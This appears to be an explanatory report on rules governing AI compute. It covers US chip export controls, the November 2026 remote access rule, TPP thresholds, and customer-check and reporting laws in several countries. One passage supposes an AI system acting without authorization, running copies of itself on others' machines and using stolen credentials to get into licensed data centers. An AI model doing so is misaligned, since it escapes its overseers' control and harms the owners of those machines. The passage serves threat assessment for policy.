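# AI compute rules that cover only some countries

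## Compute rules and how they decide whom they cover

Compute rules are laws and regulations that governments use to try to control, or at least track, who uses large amounts of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence. Most of them work through hardware. A government may require a license to export AI chips, require firms that rent out chips to identify their customers, or ask for reports on where the chips go. Each rule covers only certain countries, owners and customers, and what it achieves depends on how much compute it leaves out and who can use that compute.

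### Chips and data centers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI hardware.

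Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 large systems. They counted a system as large if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. The performance of the leading systems was then doubling every nine months, so Colossus now understates how large these systems are.

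A chip generates invoices, customs entries and eventually an electricity bill as it moves from a factory to a server assembler to a data center. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of chips from vendors' earnings, analysts' figures and press reports of big purchases. Software generates far fewer records. A trained model is a file of numbers (its "weights"), and whoever holds the file can copy it in minutes. The United States wrote an export control on the weights of advanced models into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It never enforced the rule and rescinded all of it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because the weights control was rescinded along with everything else, we can't tell from this whether such a control could have worked.

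Chip counts are incomplete, though. Pilz and colleagues think their public sources captured 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's totals cover more, but they rest mostly on revenue, which a vendor books when it hands the hardware to its immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before anyone switches the chips on. The number of chips Nvidia has sold is fairly well understood, but it is much harder to find out where a given ten thousand of them are now, and this causes most of the difficulty in judging coverage.

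### Two units for counting

Counting chips is a misleading way to measure computing power, since a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Researchers have settled on one unit and regulators on another, closely related one.

The researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that became the standard for AI work in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Many chips can skip the zeros in specially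 prepared data, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting higher speed.

US export law uses total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as twice the number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers, summed over all the processing units on the chip. A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count it as two operations, hence the "twice", and so anyone can take the advertised figure and multiply it by the bit length. Only dense operations count. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with the zero-skipping and half that without it, which gives:

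1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figure gives the same result, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. If a chip's modes give different results, the highest one counts. The 2023 rule controlled data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 covers smaller chips with high performance per square millimetre of silicon, so a designer cannot avoid the rule by splitting a big chip into smaller ones.

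TPP and H100e can give different results for a chip with no 8-bit mode, because Epoch AI's formula then uses the chip's 16-bit speed. For example, a hypothetical chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and supports nothing shorter has a TPP of 16,000, a little above the H100's, but on a plain reading of Epoch AI's method it counts as about half an H100e. Anyone who converts a legal threshold into a number of chips should check for this difference first.

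Both units also leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal when a model is running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for these factors, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. US regulators have partly addressed the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, relaxed its policy on some sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That rule sets ceilings on both memory bandwidth and TPP, the latter at 21,000.

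### Licenses, customer checks and reports

An export control makes a shipment illegal unless the government has granted an export license. Of the common instruments, only export controls can stop a chip from arriving. US controls apply to exports from the United States, to many chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and to later resales abroad.

A customer check, or know-your-customer (KYC) duty, requires a seller or cloud provider to find out who its customer is and who owns that customer. The company keeps this information in its own files, and its usefulness depends on how thoroughly the company checked. A reporting duty requires the company to give such information to a government. Reporting doesn't block anything by itself, but without it officials may not know what to block.

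A single regulation can combine customer checks with reporting duties. To qualify for the more lenient review of sales to China under the January 2026 policy, an exporter must show in its license application that the recipient screens its own customers. It must also list the remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Different duties often bind different parties, so it helps to consider separately whom each one binds.

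### Item, place, headquarters, use

A rule needs some fact to attach to, and there are four common ones.

The item test depends on the chip itself, usually through a performance threshold such as the 4,800 TPP above. The place test depends on where the chip is going. The headquarters test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, regardless of where the chips are. The US uses this test in a license requirement for companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, its list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance confirms that the requirement stayed in force while the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced. The use test depends on what somebody does with the chip after delivery, including whom they run it for.

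The item test comes first, and a chip that falls below its threshold normally needs no license. If the chip is above the threshold, any one of the other three facts can be enough to require a license, so the rules cover more than shipments to restricted countries.

When export rules consider both location and headquarters, a Chinese company may have a better chance of a license for chips in China than for the same chips at its own subsidiary abroad. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS reviews exports of Nvidia's H200 to users inside China case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. If the chip is going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

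Until recently, compute rules rarely covered the use of chips. BIS used to advise that its rules did not apply to renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a license for chips in data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5.

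### One cluster under each rule

Suppose a Japanese company buys 10,000 H100s, houses them in Malaysia and rents all of them to an AI developer whose parent company is in China. This kind of arrangement is ordinary. The hardware would cost about $350 million at Colossus's cost per chip. The chips alone would draw up to 7 megawatts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb doubles that to allow for everything around them, so the site would need roughly 14 megawatts. The cluster would total 158 million TPP, the unit the law uses.

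| What the rule attaches to | Result for this cluster | A change that would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Item: 4,800 TPP or more | Covered, at 15,832 per chip | Weaker chips |
| Place: US license for chips going to Malaysia | Covered since 19 November 2026 | A site in a country without that requirement, or a buyer with a US parent that meets the reporting terms |
| Headquarters: buyer or its parent based in Macau or Country Group D:5 | Missed, since the buyer is Japanese | A Chinese group takes over the buyer |
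| Use: more than 12 million TPP supplied to a company based there | Covered, at about 13 times the threshold | The developer rents 700 chips, and the site has no other such customers |

The third row simplifies a disputed point. BIS now says its older headquarters test has always covered companies that rent chips as well as those that buy them, because the chips were "for" the Chinese company. National Law Review finds this reading hard to take seriously.

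The use test depends on what the exporter knows, so under the remote access rule BIS expects the exporter to keep records of the data center's own checks on its customers, including whether they have direct or indirect Chinese ownership. If the data center can't or won't answer, the exporter has to resolve that before it ships. These checks work well enough against a tenant that trades under its own name, but if the tenant rents through a newly formed company in a fourth country, with a local director and a hidden owner, they are only as good as the ownership papers. The tenant may also arrive after the chips do. The rule requires authorization for a later change of use, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

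Reports would give an incomplete picture of the same cluster. The new US monthly report must include the parties, their ultimate parents, the product and the quantity, but it applies to shipments that don't need a license because the buyer has a US parent. The Japanese buyer needs a license, so it doesn't file this report. Malaysia plans its own reporting requirement. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their imports of these processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). As described, that requirement would reveal the cluster's 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts but not its Chinese tenant.

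Public statistics also fail to show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company, so these would count as the Japanese firm's. A count based on customs records would place them in Malaysia. Neither would show them as compute available to a Chinese developer, although that developer is their only user.

### Who might use what is left out

An unsanctioned actor is anyone or anything that uses large amounts of compute without the permission of the governments concerned. Examples include a state under embargo, a company that gets around a license requirement, a criminal group, and an AI system that acts without authorization, such as by running copies of itself on machines without their owners' consent. Rules that cover only some countries may stop some of these actors but not others, because they need different amounts of compute and get it in different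 ways.

A foreign license requirement can't stop a state from making chips or taking over those already on its soil, so the relevant measure is what the state can produce and what it already holds. A company that wants to train a leading model needs many thousands of chips working together for months. It also has a parent company, a bank and a reputation with suppliers, so the headquarters test and the customer checks suit this kind of actor best.

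A criminal group may want only to run a model that someone else trained. Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 server has about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of the remote access threshold. If one server is enough for the group, it makes little difference whether the rules cover 80% or 95% of the world's chips.

Unlike the other actors, the AI system has no headquarters or nationality, and an ownership check would find only the person or front company whose account it was using. It could also run on chips that the rules cover, by using stolen credentials to get into a fully licensed data center whose operator had filed every report. A count of the compute available to it should therefore include covered compute, at least to the extent that security there is weak.

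Judging coverage takes five steps, in a set order. The first is to find which rule applies to a given chip in a given place on a given date. The second is to count the chips under each rule. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which gives a first sense of the proportions. The third is to account for smuggled chips, whose number means little without a total to compare it with. The fourth is to add the chips that the rules never touched, mainly those China makes for itself and those already in place when a rule took effect. The last is to consider who might use the compute left outside the rules, because the same amount can be far too little for a company training a leading model and far more than a criminal group could use.

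## Where US export controls require a license

Judging coverage starts with finding which rule applies to a given chip. The US rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS maintains. The largest recent change to the EAR is the remote access rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, but BIS can still amend it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Two law-firm summaries dated 1 December 2026, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, mention no amendment. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where most people would write "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.

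### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Since nearly all AI chips come from Taiwan, a law limited to goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made goods under US export law. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* states that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it meets both a product scope and a destination scope. The product scope covers advanced chips made with US technology and servers that contain them. The destination scope is now worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

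A chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. If chips made in Taiwan are sold to a German cloud company in Frankfurt, US law applies to them, but the sale usually needs no license. If the German company later resells the chips to a buyer in Vietnam, or rents thousands of them to a Chinese developer, BIS can require a license even though no American takes part in the deal.

A foreign-made AI chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to it inside a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review (2026). The EAR's general exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled US content, called *de minimis*, doesn't apply in this case. A reseller also can't claim the exemption for a foreign-made server with US-made chips if it knows that a prohibited data center will use the server.

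### Four things to look up

To apply the tests of item, place, headquarters and use to a shipment, look these up in order:

1. The chip's classification. Every product on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips are in 3A090 and computers that contain them in 4A090. A ".z" ending marks products listed elsewhere, such as encryption equipment, that contain AI chips. Within 3A090, paragraph "a" holds the most powerful chips, "b" a weaker band and "c" high-bandwidth memory.
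2. The destination. This means looking up the country in BIS's country groups and then checking for special provisions, which now exist for six countries.
3. The headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent. The address on the invoice is not enough.
4. The use. The seller has to find out who will run work on the chips, including customers who rent them.

BIS judges license applications differently depending on which step produces the requirement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS decides case by case on applications for the five countries added in November and for data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS presumes denial for direct sales to an embargoed country or to a company based in one, except for the limited route for H200-class chips going to China and Macau.

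These license rules give a Chinese company a reason to rent chips rather than buy them. Suppose it wants to use 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips in Thailand. If its own Thai subsidiary tries to buy them, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, but if a Thai cloud company buys them and the Chinese company is one of several tenants, BIS considers the application on its merits.

### Destinations

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for advanced chips remained in the written law, but BIS was not enforcing it. According to Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in July 2026 BIS was enforcing a license requirement for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country also appeared in A:5 or A:6. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 concerns missile technology.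 Groups A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners.

The remote access rule puts the license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 back into the regulations. Little changed in practice for Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, but the change was large for Malaysia. A Malaysian-owned company could import H100s without a US license on 18 November and needed one the next day. The same is true of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these five countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will be diverted, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or be moved to a more restricted country group.

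Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the new requirement in the five countries if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centers in Malaysia without applying for licenses, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply.

The table shows where exports of chips in 3A090.a require a license. Its Group D countries are those in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups.

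| Destination | License needed because of the destination? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and other embargoed countries | Yes | Group D:5 |
| Macau | Yes | Groups D:1 and D:4 |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Pakistan | Yes | Group D:4 |
| Vietnam, Mongolia, Uzbekistan | Yes | Group D:1 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier files monthly reports | Named in the remote access rule |
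| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved the recipient and every end user | Special provision of July 2026 |
| Taiwan | No | Listed in Group D, but only in D:3 |
| Japan, Germany, France, United Kingdom | No | Not in D:1, D:4 or D:5 |

A "no" in the table settles only the second step. The buyer's parent company or the eventual user can still make a license necessary.

The subgroup matters because, as Taiwan's row shows, a country can be in Group D for chemical and biological weapons controls (D:3), which have no bearing on AI chips. The lists also change. In February 2026 BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 after the United States lifted its arms embargo on the country, but the list of restricted countries that Katten published in November still included it. The headquarters test no longer covers Cambodian companies, but chips going to Cambodia may still need a license if the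 country is in another subgroup.

The rules are most complicated for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 BIS moved the country from D:4 to A:5. That change alone would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement through a separate provision and exempted certain recipients. Government agencies are exempt, but government-owned companies are not. Listed US AI companies and their subsidiaries in the country are also exempt, as are two Emirati AI companies, which must either become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The exemption covers a shipment only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the approved list. The EAR's restrictions on particular uses still apply, so an approved Emirati data center would need a license to supply large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

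### Companies with a parent in a listed country

The headquarters test dates from 17 November 2023. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the test still covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). An analysis on Mondaq gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license.

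The license requirement also applies in countries with no destination rule. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs a license for chips that a German company there could buy without one.

The rule is less clear about companies that people in China control but that have no Chinese parent company. Its summary refers to companies that are headquartered in a listed place or whose ultimate parent is. On that wording, a Singaporean company with a Chinese founder and some Chinese investors would not count. But under the rule, suppliers should also check for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in listed countries, and one reason BIS gives is that companies could avoid the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Holland & Knight think this suggests a broad reading of "ultimate parent" that includes control. Jones Day go further and describe the new control on data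 centers as covering any entity that people or companies in a listed country own or control. A careful supplier would ask BIS about a company under Chinese control, but the narrower reading fits the rule's summary better.

### Data centers that serve companies from listed countries

The new control, in section 744.24 of the EAR, applies if a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data center that serves, or will serve, companies from Macau or D:5 countries above the threshold of 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum over all the chips concerned. The control covers foreign data centers everywhere, including those in Japan and Germany, and WilmerHale points out that it has no exception for data centers run by US companies. So the American cloud company in Malaysia may need a license because of its tenants, even though its location doesn't trigger the requirement.

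National Law Review (2026) converted the threshold into hardware. At 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H100s to exceed it:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

Nvidia's newer B300 has about 54,000 TPP, so 223 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72. Three racks total about 11.7 million TPP, and a fourth takes the total over the threshold. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of TPP, as chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach it.

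This threshold is small by the standards of AI data centers. At Colossus's cost per chip, 758 H100s would cost about $27 million, and they would draw roughly 1.1 megawatts including supporting equipment. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look carefully at data centers above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half the amount that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a license.

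TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much capacity a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A Chinese company could run 757 H100s all year and stay below the threshold, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week.

#### Several sites and several tenants

To prevent evasion, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so a cloud company can't stay under the threshold by placing 700 H100s for the same Chinese customer in each of its connected sites.

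The position is different if the customer rents from unrelated companies. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten such operators would have 7,000, more than nine times the threshold, but no single operator would exceed it. BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites by running one job across them, but it would first have to find out about all ten contracts. Training a large model across such scattered sites is difficult, but running finished models would work well because each site can answer requests on its own. As a partial remedy, the rule allows BIS to notify individual companies that they need a license for particular items or destinations.

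Lawyers also describe the total differently when a data center has several Chinese tenants. Katten advises operators to track the computing power allocated to each customer group. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting what "companies within the [interim final rule's] scope receive" at a site, which suggests adding all such tenants together. A site with ten unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 700 H100s, would be outside the rule if tenants are counted separately, but far over the limit if they are added together. The word "aggregate" doesn't settle the matter, because it refers to adding up chips. Morrison Foerster lists the method of aggregation among the issues companies should raise in comments to BIS.

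#### What the supplier has to know

The license requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers and their owners, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption gives sellers a strong reason to insist on answers, because without it they would be safest not asking.

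The rule also applies after the chips are sold. Suppliers that ship without a license must tell the recipient that a later switch to the restricted use needs BIS's authorization. Whoever owns or operates the chips by then must obtain it, even if that company had no part in the original purchase. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license if they want to continue.

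#### Recommender systems

The control exempts one type of work. No license is needed if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks videos on a social network or products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, and anything that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out.

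BIS's reason is that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But a cluster that ranks videos can use the same chips to train a language model, so the exemption depends on someone verifying how a tenant uses its chips over time. A report filed at the start can't show this. Companies may also hesitate to rely on the exemption because Katten found a passage in the rule's preamble that contradicts it, indicating that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

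### What the data center control ignores

Apart from this exemption, the control does not depend on what a customer is training, how large the model is, how much computing power is used to train it, or what it can do. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to forecast the weather triggers the same license requirement as one that rents them to build a leading language model, although BIS can consider the difference when it reviews the application. Leaving out these criteria makes the rule easier to apply, because a supplier can count chips much more readily than it can inspect a training run. It also means that the rule provides no information about dangerous training by anyone it does not cover.

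The control does not cover most customers based outside the listed countries. A company from Brazil or Saudi Arabia can rent 100,000 H100s in Norway without triggering it. So can a newly formed company with unknown plans, as long as it has no owner in a listed country. The control targets particular states and their companies, and it was not designed to find criminal groups or AI systems acting without authorization.

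According to the preamble, a customer from outside the listed countries also counts if it trains or helps train models for a company from a listed country, or provides models to one. This prevents a Chinese developer from having a Singaporean contractor do its training. Read literally, "providing" models could also cover an American or European AI company that rents chips abroad and sells access to its model to a Chinese-owned business. Suppliers will need BIS to clarify what "providing" covers, because the rule could otherwise cover much of the cloud industry because of ordinary software sales.

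The control also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not reach computing power rented from a US facility. A Chinese company's subsidiary could rent chips in Virginia that would require a license if they were in Malaysia. Because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, this may be the largest omission, although US authorities can investigate an American operator far more easily than a foreign one.

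### The dispute over computing services

BIS first advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power in an advisory opinion of January 2009. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley says that before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from serving customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license.

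In the new rule's preamble, BIS explains how it now interprets the 2023 headquarters requirement. It counts chips as "for an entity" from a listed country if the entity buys them through others, or if they are in a data center where the entity is the only or main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises anyone who has violated the requirement under this interpretation to report the violation.

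A tenant can meet the 50% test without reaching the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and vice versa. A Chinese tenant that rents 300 of a data center's 500 H100s is well below the threshold, at 4.7 million TPP, but it has 60% of the capacity, so on BIS's reading the older requirement applies. A Chinese tenant that rents 5,000 H100s in a data center with 100,000 has only 5% of the capacity but more than six times the threshold. In the Thai example above, if the Chinese company were the cloud provider's main tenant, BIS would treat the shipment as being for that company and might apply the presumption of denial.

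Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable, and the history supports that view. The export rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS had argued for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend that statute to remote access through cloud services. The bill won some support from both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the statute before it could regulate such access, and doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

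Two arguments support BIS's reading. "For" is a broader word than "to", and a data center built to serve a single Chinese tenant is, in an ordinary sense, for that tenant. An agency may also support a bill to remove doubts about a power it believes it already has. But these arguments give little reason to expect companies to have read the 2023 text this way when BIS's published advice suggested the opposite.

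The legal doubts are weakest where a supplier ships new chips knowing that a Chinese company will rent them. The supplier is exporting goods, and BIS already restricts exports of other goods according to their use, for example in missile systems. The requirement is harder to justify for an operator that imported its chips lawfully and later signs a Chinese tenant, since the chips stay where they are. BIS handles this by classing the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR controls. For operators that already had Chinese tenants, even the use stays the same, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition their new licenses would lift. A court could reject these last requirements and keep the control on new shipments.

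The rule may also lack firm support within the government. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The dispute mostly affects the date from which compute is counted as covered. If a Chinese company was renting all of a Malaysian cluster in 2024, the cluster was already covered on BIS's reading and its chips needed a license, although renting it out was lawful under the earlier guidance. Analysts can allow for both views by dating the control on remote access from 19 November 2026 and listing older clusters with a majority Chinese tenant separately.

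## Which countries require customer checks or reports on AI computing

The remote access rule makes suppliers ask data centers about their customers, which helps only if the data centers know who those customers are. Few governments require anyone to identify them. India has required cloud companies to do so since 2022. The United States proposed a similar requirement in 2024 but never adopted it, and Malaysia is still drafting a disclosure law that it announced in November 2026. Most reporting laws in Europe and the American states apply to companies that develop AI models, and governments learn little from them about who is renting chips.

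The table shows the main duties as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Regime | Who bears the duty | What triggers it | What the authority learns | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule | Chip supplier | Shipping advanced chips abroad | Details in license applications; monthly reports on exempt shipments to five countries | Yes |
| US cloud customer proposal, January 2024 | US cloud provider and its foreign resellers | Opening accounts; a foreign customer training a large model | Information on foreign customers and their training runs | No |
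| EU AI Act | Model developer | Training with more than 10^25 operations, for a model on the EU market | That the model exists; on request, how much compute it took | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Model developer | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Safety plans and serious incidents | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model developer | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Safety plans and serious incidents | From 1 January 2027 |
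| Malaysia's chip permit | Exporter or shipper | US-origin AI chips leaving or passing through | Which chips are leaving | Yes, since July 2025 |
| Malaysia's disclosure plan | Data center operator | Holding chips under US export controls | Number of chips, power use, location, operator, largest customers | No; bill expected in 2027 |
| India's cybersecurity directions | Cloud provider or data center | Any customer | Name, ownership and purpose, if the agency asks | Yes, since 2022 |

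### The American proposal

In January 2024 BIS proposed that US cloud companies check their customers much as banks do. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that providers would have had to identify the "beneficial owner" behind every account and tell the government about their foreign customers. According to Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024), a beneficial owner was a person who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run the same checks, and the US provider would have been responsible for their compliance.

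The proposal would also have let the Commerce Department restrict or cut off customers and countries involved in cyberattacks, and it would have required providers to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models (Mayer Brown, 2024).

Even if BIS had adopted the whole proposal, the rules would have missed much of the rental market in Southeast Asia. They would not have covered a Malaysian cloud company that buys its own Nvidia servers, or the Japanese-owned cluster in Malaysia described earlier, because neither is a US provider or a reseller of a US provider's services.

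The comment period closed in April 2024, and two years later ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was still urging the Commerce Department to implement the proposal. The customer checks are based on an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, but the reports on AI training were based on Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department could probably finish the customer checks under the existing 2021 order, but it would need new authority to require the reports.

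Congress might bring about some customer checks in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported in November that the bill was waiting for the Senate. Cloud companies could hardly comply with controls on remote access without knowing who their customers are.

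### Laws on model developers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also document the computing resources and time that training took, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. The Act does not require the developer to say who owned the chips, and it applies only to models offered on the EU market. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia and sells it only in China does not have to notify the Commission.

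California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers.

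California's legislature also passed a customer check in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 does not include that requirement.

All these laws rely on a company to count its own computing operations and report them. That works for OpenAI or Google, which sell well-known products and have a lot to lose. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but only after learning that the model exists.

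The thresholds are also hard to compare with those in the export rules, because they count the total operations in a training run, while the export rules measure the speed of the chips. Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s, the most the remote access threshold allows, and achieves 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is realistic for a large training run. It would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU's 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. A company that rents 50,000 chips only to run a model it has downloaded would never reach either threshold, because running a model does not count as training it.

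### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export US-origin AI chips or ship them through the country. The rule doesn't cover chips that stay in a Malaysian data center, even if a customer in Beijing uses all of their computing capacity.

Malaysia's disclosure plan would reveal more. When Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, presented it on 12 November 2026, he said he wanted to be sure that companies imported restricted chips for use in Malaysia and not for re-export, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to disclose chip imports, power use, the location of each site, and the identities of operators and "hyperscale" (very large) customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Of these disclosures, only the customers' identities could expose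 a Chinese tenant, and a tenant renting 1,000 chips might be too small to count as hyperscale.

Within two weeks, the minister had narrowed the plan to chips under US export controls (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). A data center that uses only Huawei chips would therefore not have to declare them.

"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Malaysia's Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of buyers. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that in November he had suggested that American authorities vet the buyers and tell Malaysia who they were. But BIS expects suppliers to get their answers from the data centers, and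 the analyst Royce Tan told the Malaysian press that most data centers have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers.

BIS should be able to provide part of that list from the license applications and monthly reports that the remote access rule requires. For chips that arrived before the rule, Malaysia would need sales records from Nvidia and the server makers.

Power use is a poor substitute for counting chips. The 14 megawatts that supply the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could instead supply 7,000 of the newer B200s, which are rated at 1,000 watts each, compared with 700 for the H100. A B200 does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100, so the site would then hold about 17,500 H100e. Tom's Hardware adds that chips rarely draw exactly their rated power and may sit in storage for a while after import. It concludes that reliable verification would require physical audits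 or a way to track individual chips.

### Other host countries

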